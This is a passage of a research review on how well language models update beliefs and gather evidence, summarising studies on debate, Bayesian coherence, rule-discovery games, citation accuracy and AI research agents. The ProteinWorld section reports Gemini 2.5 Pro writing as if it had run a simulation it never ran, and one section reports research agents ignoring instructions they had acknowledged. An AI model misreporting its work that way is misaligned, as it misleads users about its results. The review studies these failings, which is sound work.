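Lechner and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by d, the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters cannot avoid in the worst case, assuming that they don't randomize and that every verdict follows the judge's true standards. If k verdicts are corrupted, there are problems on which every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes. With d = 5 and k = 10, that is 50 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

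The construction shows where the mistakes come from. For d = 5, there is one question and 20 possible arguments. Either the answer is no, or it is yes and exactly one of the arguments proves it. The debaters can try two arguments in each round. With a reliable judge, they have tried every argument after 10 rounds, and if they alternate between yes and no until then, they make at most five mistakes. If the judge may wrongly reject the winning argument up to ten times, the debaters cannot rule out an argument until it has failed 11 times. They may then need 110 rounds and make up to 55 mistakes by alternating. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer mistakes.

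In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt. If k of these answers are wrong, the number of mistakes is at most

$$k+O\left(\sqrt{kL}+L\right)$$

where L measures the difficulty of the problem, much as d does, and O hides a constant factor. As wrong answers accumulate, the cost of each one falls towards a single mistake. In the hard cases for debate, it stays proportional to d. If the hidden constant were 1 and L were 5, 1,000 wrong answers would cost about 1,076 mistakes, while 1,000 wrong verdicts with d = 5 could cost about 5,000.

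Errors can make verdicts useless for learning. In another example, the debaters choose their arguments at random, and a reliable judge's verdict is correct three times out of four. The debaters can soon learn the answer from the majority of past verdicts, so they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a third of the verdicts are replaced by wrong ones, exactly half of all verdicts are correct, and they give no information about the answer.

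Lechner and colleagues chose these examples so that errors would do a lot of damage, and errors may do less damage in many other problems. They also prove that a randomized method makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, which is 800 for d = 5 and k = 10. How much damage real judges do depends on how often they err and on which arguments, and only experiments can show that.

Where checked answers exist, the comparison with ordinary online learning favours using them. Debate is meant for questions without checked answers, but even there the theorems are about correct verdicts, so a Proposer that gives the right answer for bad reasons makes no mistake in this model. Bob's probabilities in the prover-estimator protocol come closer to measuring good judgment, but they only have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth.

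None of these results shows that pretraining cannot produce the same skill, because none of the papers includes pretraining in its model.

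## Comparisons of belief updating across model sizes

If scale alone produces sound evidential reasoning, larger models should follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update their confidence, even before post-training. The closest test compares base models of many sizes. Most other experiments use post-trained models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

### How to measure a change of confidence

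Researchers need to measure how confident a model is before and after it reads the evidence. The simplest way is to ask it for a percentage. If the model must answer A or B, they can also treat the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token as its confidence in that answer. A third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

These methods do not always give the same result. Kim and colleagues used all three on the same models. Passages that reached the right answer by guesswork slightly raised confidence as measured by token probabilities or repeated answers, but did not significantly change the percentages the models stated.

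Counting a model's answers can also exaggerate its beliefs. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. They measured GPT-4o's belief in a hypothesis by asking it 30 times whether the hypothesis was true, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. At that setting, a model that gave "true" a probability of 75% would answer "true" about 83% of the time. They later replaced the yes-or-no question with five graded answers because they thought the yes-or-no version overstated moderate beliefs.

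Researchers can compare the measured change with either of two standards. The first is the Bayes factor that the model itself assigns to the evidence, which tests whether the model's beliefs are coherent. The second is a correct answer worked out independently, which is possible when researchers set up the situation themselves, such as by choosing a coin's bias. A model can meet the first standard but fail the second, for example by wrongly judging an anonymous post to be 50 times more likely if the factory is guilty than if it is innocent, and then multiplying its odds of guilt by 50.

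### Coherence in base models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* uses the first standard. Its test items are short conversations in which a speaker expresses a taste. In one, the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers record the probability the model assigns to "Jane Austen" and to "William Shakespeare" as the next words, with and without that remark. To measure how strongly the model treats the remark as evidence for Austen over Shakespeare, they have the speaker name each author first and record the probability the model then assigns to the remark.

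Write x for the remark and c₁ and c₂ for the two authors. The change that Bayes' rule requires and the change that the model makes are

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

where every probability comes from the model. A perfectly coherent model would make the two equal every time. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC, is the correlation between the two changes across the whole dataset:

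$$\text{BCC}=\text{Corr}(\Delta_{\text{expected}},\Delta_{\text{observed}})$$

GPT-4o generated the dataset, which covers ten categories, such as novelists and schools of philosophy, and yields 6,460 comparisons. The researchers tested five families of base models, and the table gives the results for a small and a large model from each.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
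|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74% and 76% |

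The BCC rose with size in every family, except between two GPT-2 models. The slope measures how far a model moves for each unit it should move, so a perfect updater would have a slope of 1. The best slope here is 0.48. At that rate, evidence that should multiply the resident's odds by four would multiply them by about two, raising her confidence from 20% to 33% instead of 50%. The researchers do not know why all the models moved too little, but they found that the slope was lower for remarks to which the models gave lower probabilities. Most of the remarks had much lower probabilities than the names.

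The BCC can hide this failing because a correlation ignores the size of the changes. A model that always moved a tenth of the required distance would score a perfect 1. The researchers accepted this because the obvious alternative, averaging the squared gap between the two changes, would give a perfect score to a model that assigned every word the same probability and so never updated. An earlier study by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the researchers suspect that its error-based measure penalized the more confident model. Whether updating is found to improve with scale therefore depends partly on the measure used.

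The correlation with training length was not statistically significant and was based on only four Pythia models. Across all the models, the BCC rose significantly with scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but not with scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, or MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. MuSR includes murder mysteries, so it is probably the closest of the six to evidential reasoning. But the sample of models was small, and the researchers give little weight to either result.

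The test result does not depend on whether people who like social observers really prefer Austen. A high BCC shows that a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, and a model with false beliefs can still score very high.

### When larger models were less truthful

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) gave a well-known example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. Their benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. This makes sense, since a model that is better at predicting human writing will also be better at reproducing popular mistakes.

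Later results were more favourable to scale. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two of the company's models on *TruthfulQA* without giving them worked examples. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 29.5%. Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters but about four times as much training text, scored 43.6%. Pretraining on more text had raised scores on a test where adding parameters had seemed to lower them. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then retested 11 tasks that had shown inverse scaling, using models of up to 540 billion parameters, and only four still showed it.

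According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA*, and the large improvement came after post-training. The questions and answers have been on the web for years, so current models may score highly partly because they memorized them. Inverse scaling on this benchmark occurred only in certain models, but it shows that a model can get better at predicting text without giving truer answers.

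### Better guesses about people, worse predictions

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models received evidence bit by bit and answered multiple-choice questions along the way. The researchers used the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence, and rotated the order of the options so that any bias towards one letter would cancel out.

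The first of the three kinds of task was to estimate the bias of a coin. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{1+h}{2+n}$$

after h heads in n flips. Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 67%. Over 100 flips, the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far and gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Larger models did distinguish better between coins with different biases, so size improved their sense of direction but not their sense of proportion. The base models in the previous experiment all moved too little, but the two experiments differ in both their tasks and the training of their models, so it is hard to say what caused the contrast.

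The second kind of task required two steps. The models read 50 film ratings by one viewer, who belonged to one of four types. They had to work out the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The researchers hid the films' titles and genres so that the models could use only the pattern of ratings. They scored each answer by how far its probabilities were from the correct ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

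| Model | Error about the viewer's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models identified the viewer best, but within each family the predicted ratings got further from the correct probabilities with each increase in size.

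This can happen because a good prediction has to account for the remaining uncertainty about the viewer's type. Suppose a model is rightly 70% sure that the viewer is of type A and 30% sure of type B. Viewers of type A give the film five stars 60% of the time, and viewers of type B 10% of the time. The correct probability of five stars is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. A model that treats its best guess as certain will predict 60%, and one that relies only on the fact that type A likes the film may predict 90%. Another model may identify the type but not use it. There is some evidence for this last failure, because several models predicted better when Samanta and colleagues added each model's own best guess about the type to the question, though the gains were modest and uneven.

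Some of the error comes from the design. The prompt gave the models only each type's average rating for a film, whereas the correct answer depended on the full spread of ratings. An average of four stars could mean that everyone gave four, or that half gave three and half gave five. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some gap as a result, but it does not by itself explain why the gap grew with model size. Larger models may have put more of their probability on a single rating, much as they went to extremes with the coin, which would take them further from a correct answer that was spread across several ratings.

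In the third kind of task, simulated patients could mislead the models by how they described their symptoms. Some were accurate, while others exaggerated their symptoms, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but they did not reliably use this to judge how urgent the case was. Even with accurate patients, the models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the cases labelled urgent, often classifying them as emergencies. The largest models recognized real emergencies almost perfectly.

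Size did help in one respect in the other version of this task, which used disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Models that talked with a simulated poster took the poster's side more than models that read the same facts without a conversation, but the larger models corrected more of this bias as they received more facts.

### A strong belief and fifty facts

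Agarwal and colleagues report a larger change in confidence. GPT-4o's confidence in the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" fell from 0.96 to 0.51 after they gave it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it. They conclude that the model's strong prior had no effect and that its answer depended entirely on the text in the prompt.

Their own system combines the two explicitly. It counts the "true" answers before and after the evidence and computes

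$$\frac{1+k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}}}{2+2n}$$

where n is the number of times it asks the question at each stage. With about 30 "true" answers out of 30 before the evidence and 15 out of 30 after it, this gives 46/62, or 0.74. The formula gives the two sets of answers equal weight, so the result is about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51.

A confidence of 0.74 may not be correct either. If the facts are independent and equally strong, each supporting fact cancels a contradicting one, the Bayes factor for all 50 is 1, and confidence should stay at 0.96. Since 0.96 is odds of 24 to 1, a fall to 0.74 is right only if the facts together are about eight times more likely when the hypothesis is false, and a fall to 0.51 only if they are about 23 times more likely.

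Small differences in strength add up over 25 pairs of facts, so these numbers may be reasonable even though they sound large. If each contradicting fact had a Bayes factor only 9% stronger than the supporting fact it was paired with, 0.74 would be about right. If it were 13% stronger, 0.51 would be. We can't tell which is the case from labels that only mark facts as for or against. The even split could also be evidence against the claim, because if health strongly predicts lifespan, a fair sample of facts should mostly support it. The researchers chose the split, but a model that treated the facts as a fair sample would have good reason to become much less confident.

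The example shows a large drop in GPT-4o's confidence but doesn't establish that the drop was excessive. Agarwal and colleagues have since added a setting that lets users decide how much the evidence should count, which leaves the hardest part of the problem to the user. They also suggest that post-training to follow instructions made the model defer to its prompt. This is plausible, but they tested only one model on one hypothesis and did not compare GPT-4o with a base model.

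### What reasoning and tools change

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, varied whether models could reason at length and use tools, rather than model size. They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that together return exactly $1. This guaranteed loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book, is possible only when someone's probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

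Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. These models could apply the rules when their earlier answers were in the conversation, but their beliefs were not consistent across separate conversations.

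Filbry and colleagues then used two games to test how five open-weight models, including Phi-4 and Qwen 3.6 35B, updated their beliefs. In Twenty Questions, the models had to guess an animal, and the researchers checked whether the models' beliefs fitted their own judgments about each answer. In ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory, the models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, and the prompt gave them every probability they needed. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they departed from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. In both games, they ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did.

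In one ProteinWorld case, for example, only two proteins remained plausible after one experiment. The result was 29 times as likely for the first as for the second, so with equal priors the correct probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, as if the result were less than twice as likely for the first. With its reasoning mode on and the same number of parameters, the model worked through Bayes' rule and got 96.7% and 3.3%.

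A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, and the usual solution is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one. In one case it wrote as if it had run one, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it gave zero to two proteins that should have had 16% and 26%. Zero is an especially bad mistake because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no later evidence can raise it from zero. Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within two percentage points of the correct values.

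This is good evidence that current models can do the arithmetic of updating without an opponent. It also suggests that size is not the only factor, since reasoning modes come from post-training. But ProteinWorld supplies the probabilities that a reasoner would normally have to judge. Twenty Questions requires models to judge probabilities themselves, but it tests only whether those judgments are consistent with one another. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

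### How far to trust a trend with size

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size, but Pythia's developers trained every model in the family on the same text in the same order. The rise in Pythia's BCC from 0.505 to 0.681 is therefore the cleanest evidence that adding parameters, with the computation they require, makes updating more coherent. But the smallest Llama model in the table scored 0.658 with about a tenth as many parameters as the largest Pythia model. Some other difference between the families, such as more text, better text or a better design, nearly made up for the smaller number of parameters.

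Post-training makes the comparison even harder. As Samanta and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but much less closely after post-training. The larger models in *BayesBench* could therefore be overconfident because of their post-training rather than their size. Researchers could test this by giving the same coin and film-rating tasks to the base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are publicly available.

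Comparing generations of a company's models is less informative. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence on science questions by 6 percentage points and its accuracy by 3, while both fell by 14 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer model was less affected, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, and their training differed in unknown ways.

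In each of the five families of base models, the BCC rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The slope rose fastest in the Qwen family, by about 0.14 for every tenfold increase. At that rate, a model would need about 100 trillion parameters to reach the target slope of 1. In the GPT-2 family, the slope fell slightly and would never reach 1 if that trend continued. These are crude projections from two models per family, and the true curve could bend either way.

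The direction of the changes improved even more slowly with size. Between the two Qwen models, a nearly fivefold increase in parameters raised the share of changes in the right direction from 74.3% to 75.8%. No model could be expected to reach 100%, because some of the remarks were meant to favour none of the options and the direction of a tiny change is largely chance. Even so, the largest base model in the study changed its beliefs in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, judged by its own assessment of the evidence.

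## Tests in which models must gather their own evidence

In most experiments on belief updating, researchers supplied the evidence. A model that does research has to find its own, and even a perfect updater learns nothing from badly chosen evidence. Suppose the resident knows there is solvent in her well, but not whether it came from the factory or from a dry cleaner. She would expect more samples from the well to contain solvent either way, so collecting them wouldn't help her decide between the two. She would learn more from soil beside the factory. To choose the more useful sample, she has to work out what each explanation predicts before she looks.

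### The 2-4-6 task

Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960, tests how well people gather their own evidence. An experimenter tells a participant that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. The participant proposes other sets of three numbers, learns whether each one fits, and tries to work out the rule. A participant who suspects "rising even numbers" may try 8-10-12 and hear that it fits. But the hidden rule is "rising numbers". A yes to 8-10-12 was certain under both rules, so its Bayes factor is 1, and it gives her no reason to prefer her guess to the true rule. If she tries 1-2-3 instead, the answer would be no if her guess were right, so the yes she gets proves it wrong.

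*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wason's task for language models and summarizes his original results. Six of his 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. They had made about 1.8 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

A test that agrees with the guess is not always wasted. If the rule had been "each number is two more than the last", 2-4-10 would have agreed with "rising even numbers" and still got a no. Such tests are weak mainly when the true rule is broader than the guess, as it was in Wason's study. A more general standard is how much the reasoner can expect a test to tell her. When every candidate rule gives a definite yes or no, this expected information, measured in bits, is

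$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the probability of a yes. It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely.

One of Jhaveri and colleagues' games starts with the sequence 97-67-37, which fits at least four rules: all the numbers are prime, at least one is prime, none is larger than the one before, and all are positive. Suppose a model thinks these four rules are equally likely. Testing 89-67-13 is useless because it fits all four. Testing 9-7-4 yields 0.81 bits of information on average, but if the sequence fits the correct rule, the model can rule out only "all prime". Testing 4-6-7 yields a full bit because it fits two of the rules and breaks the other two. A second test that separates the remaining two then identifies the correct rule. But the models had to think of the four rules themselves, and a model that has only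 one rule in mind cannot look for a test that separates it from others.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time proposed and revised hypotheses well but did not consistently beat random guessing when they chose experiments. In a game about arrangements of coloured blocks, a model playing alone ran seven experiments and then classified 4.6 of 8 new arrangements correctly, compared with 4 expected from guessing and an average of 5.3 for people. The researchers then built a system that scored 6.6. In this system, GPT-4 Turbo proposed rules and experiments, while an ordinary program tracked the rules' probabilities and picked the most informative of the proposed experiments.

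### How models search for a rule

In Jhaveri and colleagues' games, a model guessed the rule, tested three numbers, received a yes or no, and repeated this 45 times. Another model turned the latest guess into a short computer program that checked whether the tested numbers fitted it. If they did, the test counted as confirming, and otherwise as falsifying. There were eight models, though the researchers describe eleven because three played both with and without a reasoning mode. Each played 80 games.

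The table shows the results with ordinary instructions, followed by the success rates with two sets of instructions that psychologists designed for people. "Opposites" tells the player to pick a feature of an example and test numbers that are opposite in that respect. "Two rules" tells the player to give one rule for the numbers that fit and another for those that don't.

| Model | Right on first guess | Found the rule | Falsifying tests per confirming test | Found it with "Opposites" | Found it with "Two rules" |
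|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18% | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 21% | 0.37 | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 14% |
| *With reasoning* | | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13% | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 60% |
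| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 8% | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ 32B | 11% | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 78% |

Every model ran more confirming tests than falsifying ones. Larger Qwen models found more rules, but with reasoning turned on, all three sizes ran only one falsifying test for every five to seven confirming ones. Size seems to have helped them draw conclusions from their tests but not choose better tests.

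Reasoning also made all three Qwen models succeed more often, though it made their tests more one-sided. The ratios may be higher without reasoning partly because a model that picks numbers carelessly will sometimes contradict its own guess by accident. All nine of GPT-4o's successes were first guesses, so it gained nothing from testing.

Across models and instructions, more falsifying tests went with more success. This doesn't show that the tests caused the success, because the instructions could have raised both for separate reasons. In the two smaller Qwen models with reasoning, under ordinary instructions, solved games had a lower proportion of falsifying tests than unsolved ones. The scoring was also generous, because Jhaveri and colleagues counted a game as solved if any guess was right, even though the model was never told which guess was right and might have abandoned it a turn later.

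In the six runs with reasoning, the two sets of instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, "Opposites" raised the average from 19% to 25%, but "Two rules" lowered it to 13%. Some of the gain with reasoning may have come from longer thinking, because Qwen3 8B wrote about twice as much per turn when it looked for two rules. Neither longer thinking nor reduced confirmation bias explains QwQ's gain of 9 percentage points from "Opposites", because it wrote less than before and its ratio of falsifying to confirming tests barely changed.

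In a separate check, the researchers gave the Qwen models a list of 12 possible rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The "Opposites" instructions roughly doubled the ratio of falsifying to confirming tests in the two larger models, but the 14B model's success rate stayed at 79% and the 32B model's rose only from 77% to 79%. Perhaps the instructions help mainly by making a model think of rules it would otherwise miss, which is unnecessary when the model has a list.

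### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the improvement permanent through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs or its own. They recorded 72,000 tests that a Qwen model had chosen under the "Opposites" instructions, along with its reasoning, and trained a model to produce the same text when it saw only the ordinary instructions. The hidden rules in the final games were different from those in training.

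After learning from its own recorded games, Qwen3 32B found the rule 64% of the time, up from 41% and about as often as when it was given the instructions. The 8B model improved from 21% to 35% after learning from its own games, though this gain narrowly missed statistical significance. When it learned from the 32B model's games instead, it reached 59%, well above the 32B model's rate under ordinary instructions.

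To test whether what the models had learned applied beyond number games, the researchers used the Blicket test, which psychologists developed to study how children learn about causes. Some objects, called blickets, make a machine turn on. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and must work out which objects are blickets and what rule controls the machine. In this version there were four or eight objects, two or three of them blickets. The rule was that the machine turned on with all the blickets, at least one, or exactly one.

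The best test depends on which rules the player has considered. If the machine needs every blicket, trying objects one at a time never turns it on, but putting them all on and removing them one at a time shows which ones matter. If any single blicket is enough, trying objects one at a time identifies the blickets, but removing one changes nothing when two or more are on the machine. A player who considers only one of these rules can run many tests and learn very little.

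After training on the number games, Qwen3 32B solved 77% of the Blicket games, up from 57%. The 8B models, including the one that had learned a lot from the larger model's number games, improved by only 2 to 6 points, which could have been chance.

The last test used competition mathematics. The researchers told a model when its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. This time the smaller model benefited. Training on its own number games raised the 8B model's final score from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while the 32B model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Jhaveri and colleagues call this self-correction, but the models only had to try something different after being told they were wrong, without having to notice their own mistakes. That skill is useful but is a smaller part of evidential reasoning.

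### How search agents handle their sources

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Agents that write research reports must choose their sources as well as their tests, and they often lose track of which claims a source supports.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to 14 models that could search the web. In the reports by the leading companies' models, nearly all the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages. But the cited page supported the claim only 77% of the time for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 39% for the worst of this group, GPT-5 Mini. The figure for one open model was 24%.

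As the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine accurately. The scoring may exaggerate the decline, though. It checks each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages can fail twice if neither page supports all of it. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to earlier uncited sentences that it may not have been meant to support. Another model graded the claims, after the researchers had compared 50 to 100 of its judgments with their own.

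Other measurements give much better results. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), in an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks, sources supported 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% by Claude with search. These figures differ too much from those of Onweller and colleagues for any single error rate to describe search agents in general. Fabricated sources are a separate problem from real sources that don't support the claim. For STORM, an academic forerunner of these systems, most remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections absent from the sources. Adding such connections means concluding more than the evidence supports.

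Many research systems divide the work among several agents, so a finding may pass through three or four summaries before it reaches the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent in three leading open-source systems wrote with what it had received. Agents that summarized one document at a time did best, and in one system they made mistakes in fewer than 1% of sentences. In another system, an agent that summarized several documents together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. The agent that wrote the final report in that system introduced 85% of the report's errors. About a third of the errors it introduced were claims that its source material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

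Missing citations matter because an agent that loses track of where a claim came from can't tell whether two reports are independent or copies of one press release. To reduce missing citations, Hirsch and colleagues told the final writer not to use uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of other agents' notes. This raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percentage points. Their error rates are approximate, since the grading model agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

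These studies test whether a source supports a claim, not how much the agent should trust the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates trust by giving models conflicting but equally plausible facts from different kinds of source, such as newspapers, governments and social media. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studies how agents favour items by source and how to reduce this preference. Reducing it is not always an improvement, because some sources deserve more trust. The resident is right to trust a laboratory more than an anonymous post, and a model that treated them alike would judge evidence worse, even if it were less biased in one sense. Researchers need to know how reliable each source is to distinguish prejudice from good judgment.

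### Two attempts at original research

Research combines all these tasks, often without a known correct answer to check against. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

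The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

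Their main complaint was that the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then drew conclusions that the data could not support. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents readily gave up their favoured hypotheses after weak tests, which is a different error from the confirmation bias seen in the 2-4-6 task. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results. Suppose an experiment is so small that it would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, and would report a false one 5% of the time. A negative result then has a probability of 70% if the effect is real and 95% if it is not, so someone who thought the effect was 50% likely should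 lower that only to 42%. The agents treated results of this kind as close to final. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and the other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to exploring.

The agents also handled criticism badly. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. When the reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

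Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failings, although this agent did find a realistic dataset. The evidence is still thin because there were only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and no human researcher attempted the same task in six days for comparison. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not instead report that they had made too little progress. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

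### Missing ability or missing instructions

In the number games, Qwen3 32B already had much of the ability to choose better tests but did not use it by default. A paragraph of advice raised its success by 20 points, and the model kept the gain after training only on games it had played with that advice.

That explanation doesn't cover every failure. The same advice didn't help Qwen3 8B without reasoning, which stayed at 6%, and "Two rules" even made the models without reasoning perform worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *CogBias* that prompts meant to correct other biases greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list but made errors such as anchoring slightly worse.

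Kirgis and colleagues told the research agents to explore for longer, check their work with reviewers and use the rest of their budgets. The agents acknowledged some of these instructions early on and later ignored them. This doesn't prove that they lacked the underlying skill, since an agent may have it and still fail to follow an instruction over six days. But prompting alone did not produce good research, and having Claude Fable 5 rewrite the agents' instructions and software helped little.

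The ratio of falsifying tests stayed flat as the Qwen models got larger, which is evidence against the view that scale is enough. The larger models had the ability to test better but did not use it until they received additional training. However, all these models had already been through post-training, which could have created the habit of seeking confirmation or the ability to overcome it. Scale may also affect how widely models apply what they learn, since only the 32B model clearly carried its training over to the Blicket test.

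The same experiment is evidence against the claim that models must argue to improve. During training, the model imitated recorded games in which the only response to each test was a yes or a no, without playing the game itself. No opponent challenged its guesses.

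## Training on evidence without an opponent

Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to choose better tests. Other researchers have tried to teach models to adjust their confidence by the right amount after seeing a test's result. They trained the models with good examples to imitate or automatic scores, without an opponent, so their experiments bear directly on the view that feedback is enough.

### Imitating an ideal reasoner

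Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a task for which they could calculate an ideal reasoner's answers. A simulated traveller chooses flights according to one of 624 possible sets of hidden preferences, and an assistant tries to predict the choices. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the traveller chose. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would score 33%.

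The ideal reasoner, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. If the traveller picks an expensive direct flight over two cheap ones with stops, the Assistant shifts probability towards the preferences that fit this choice. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value under these updated probabilities. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

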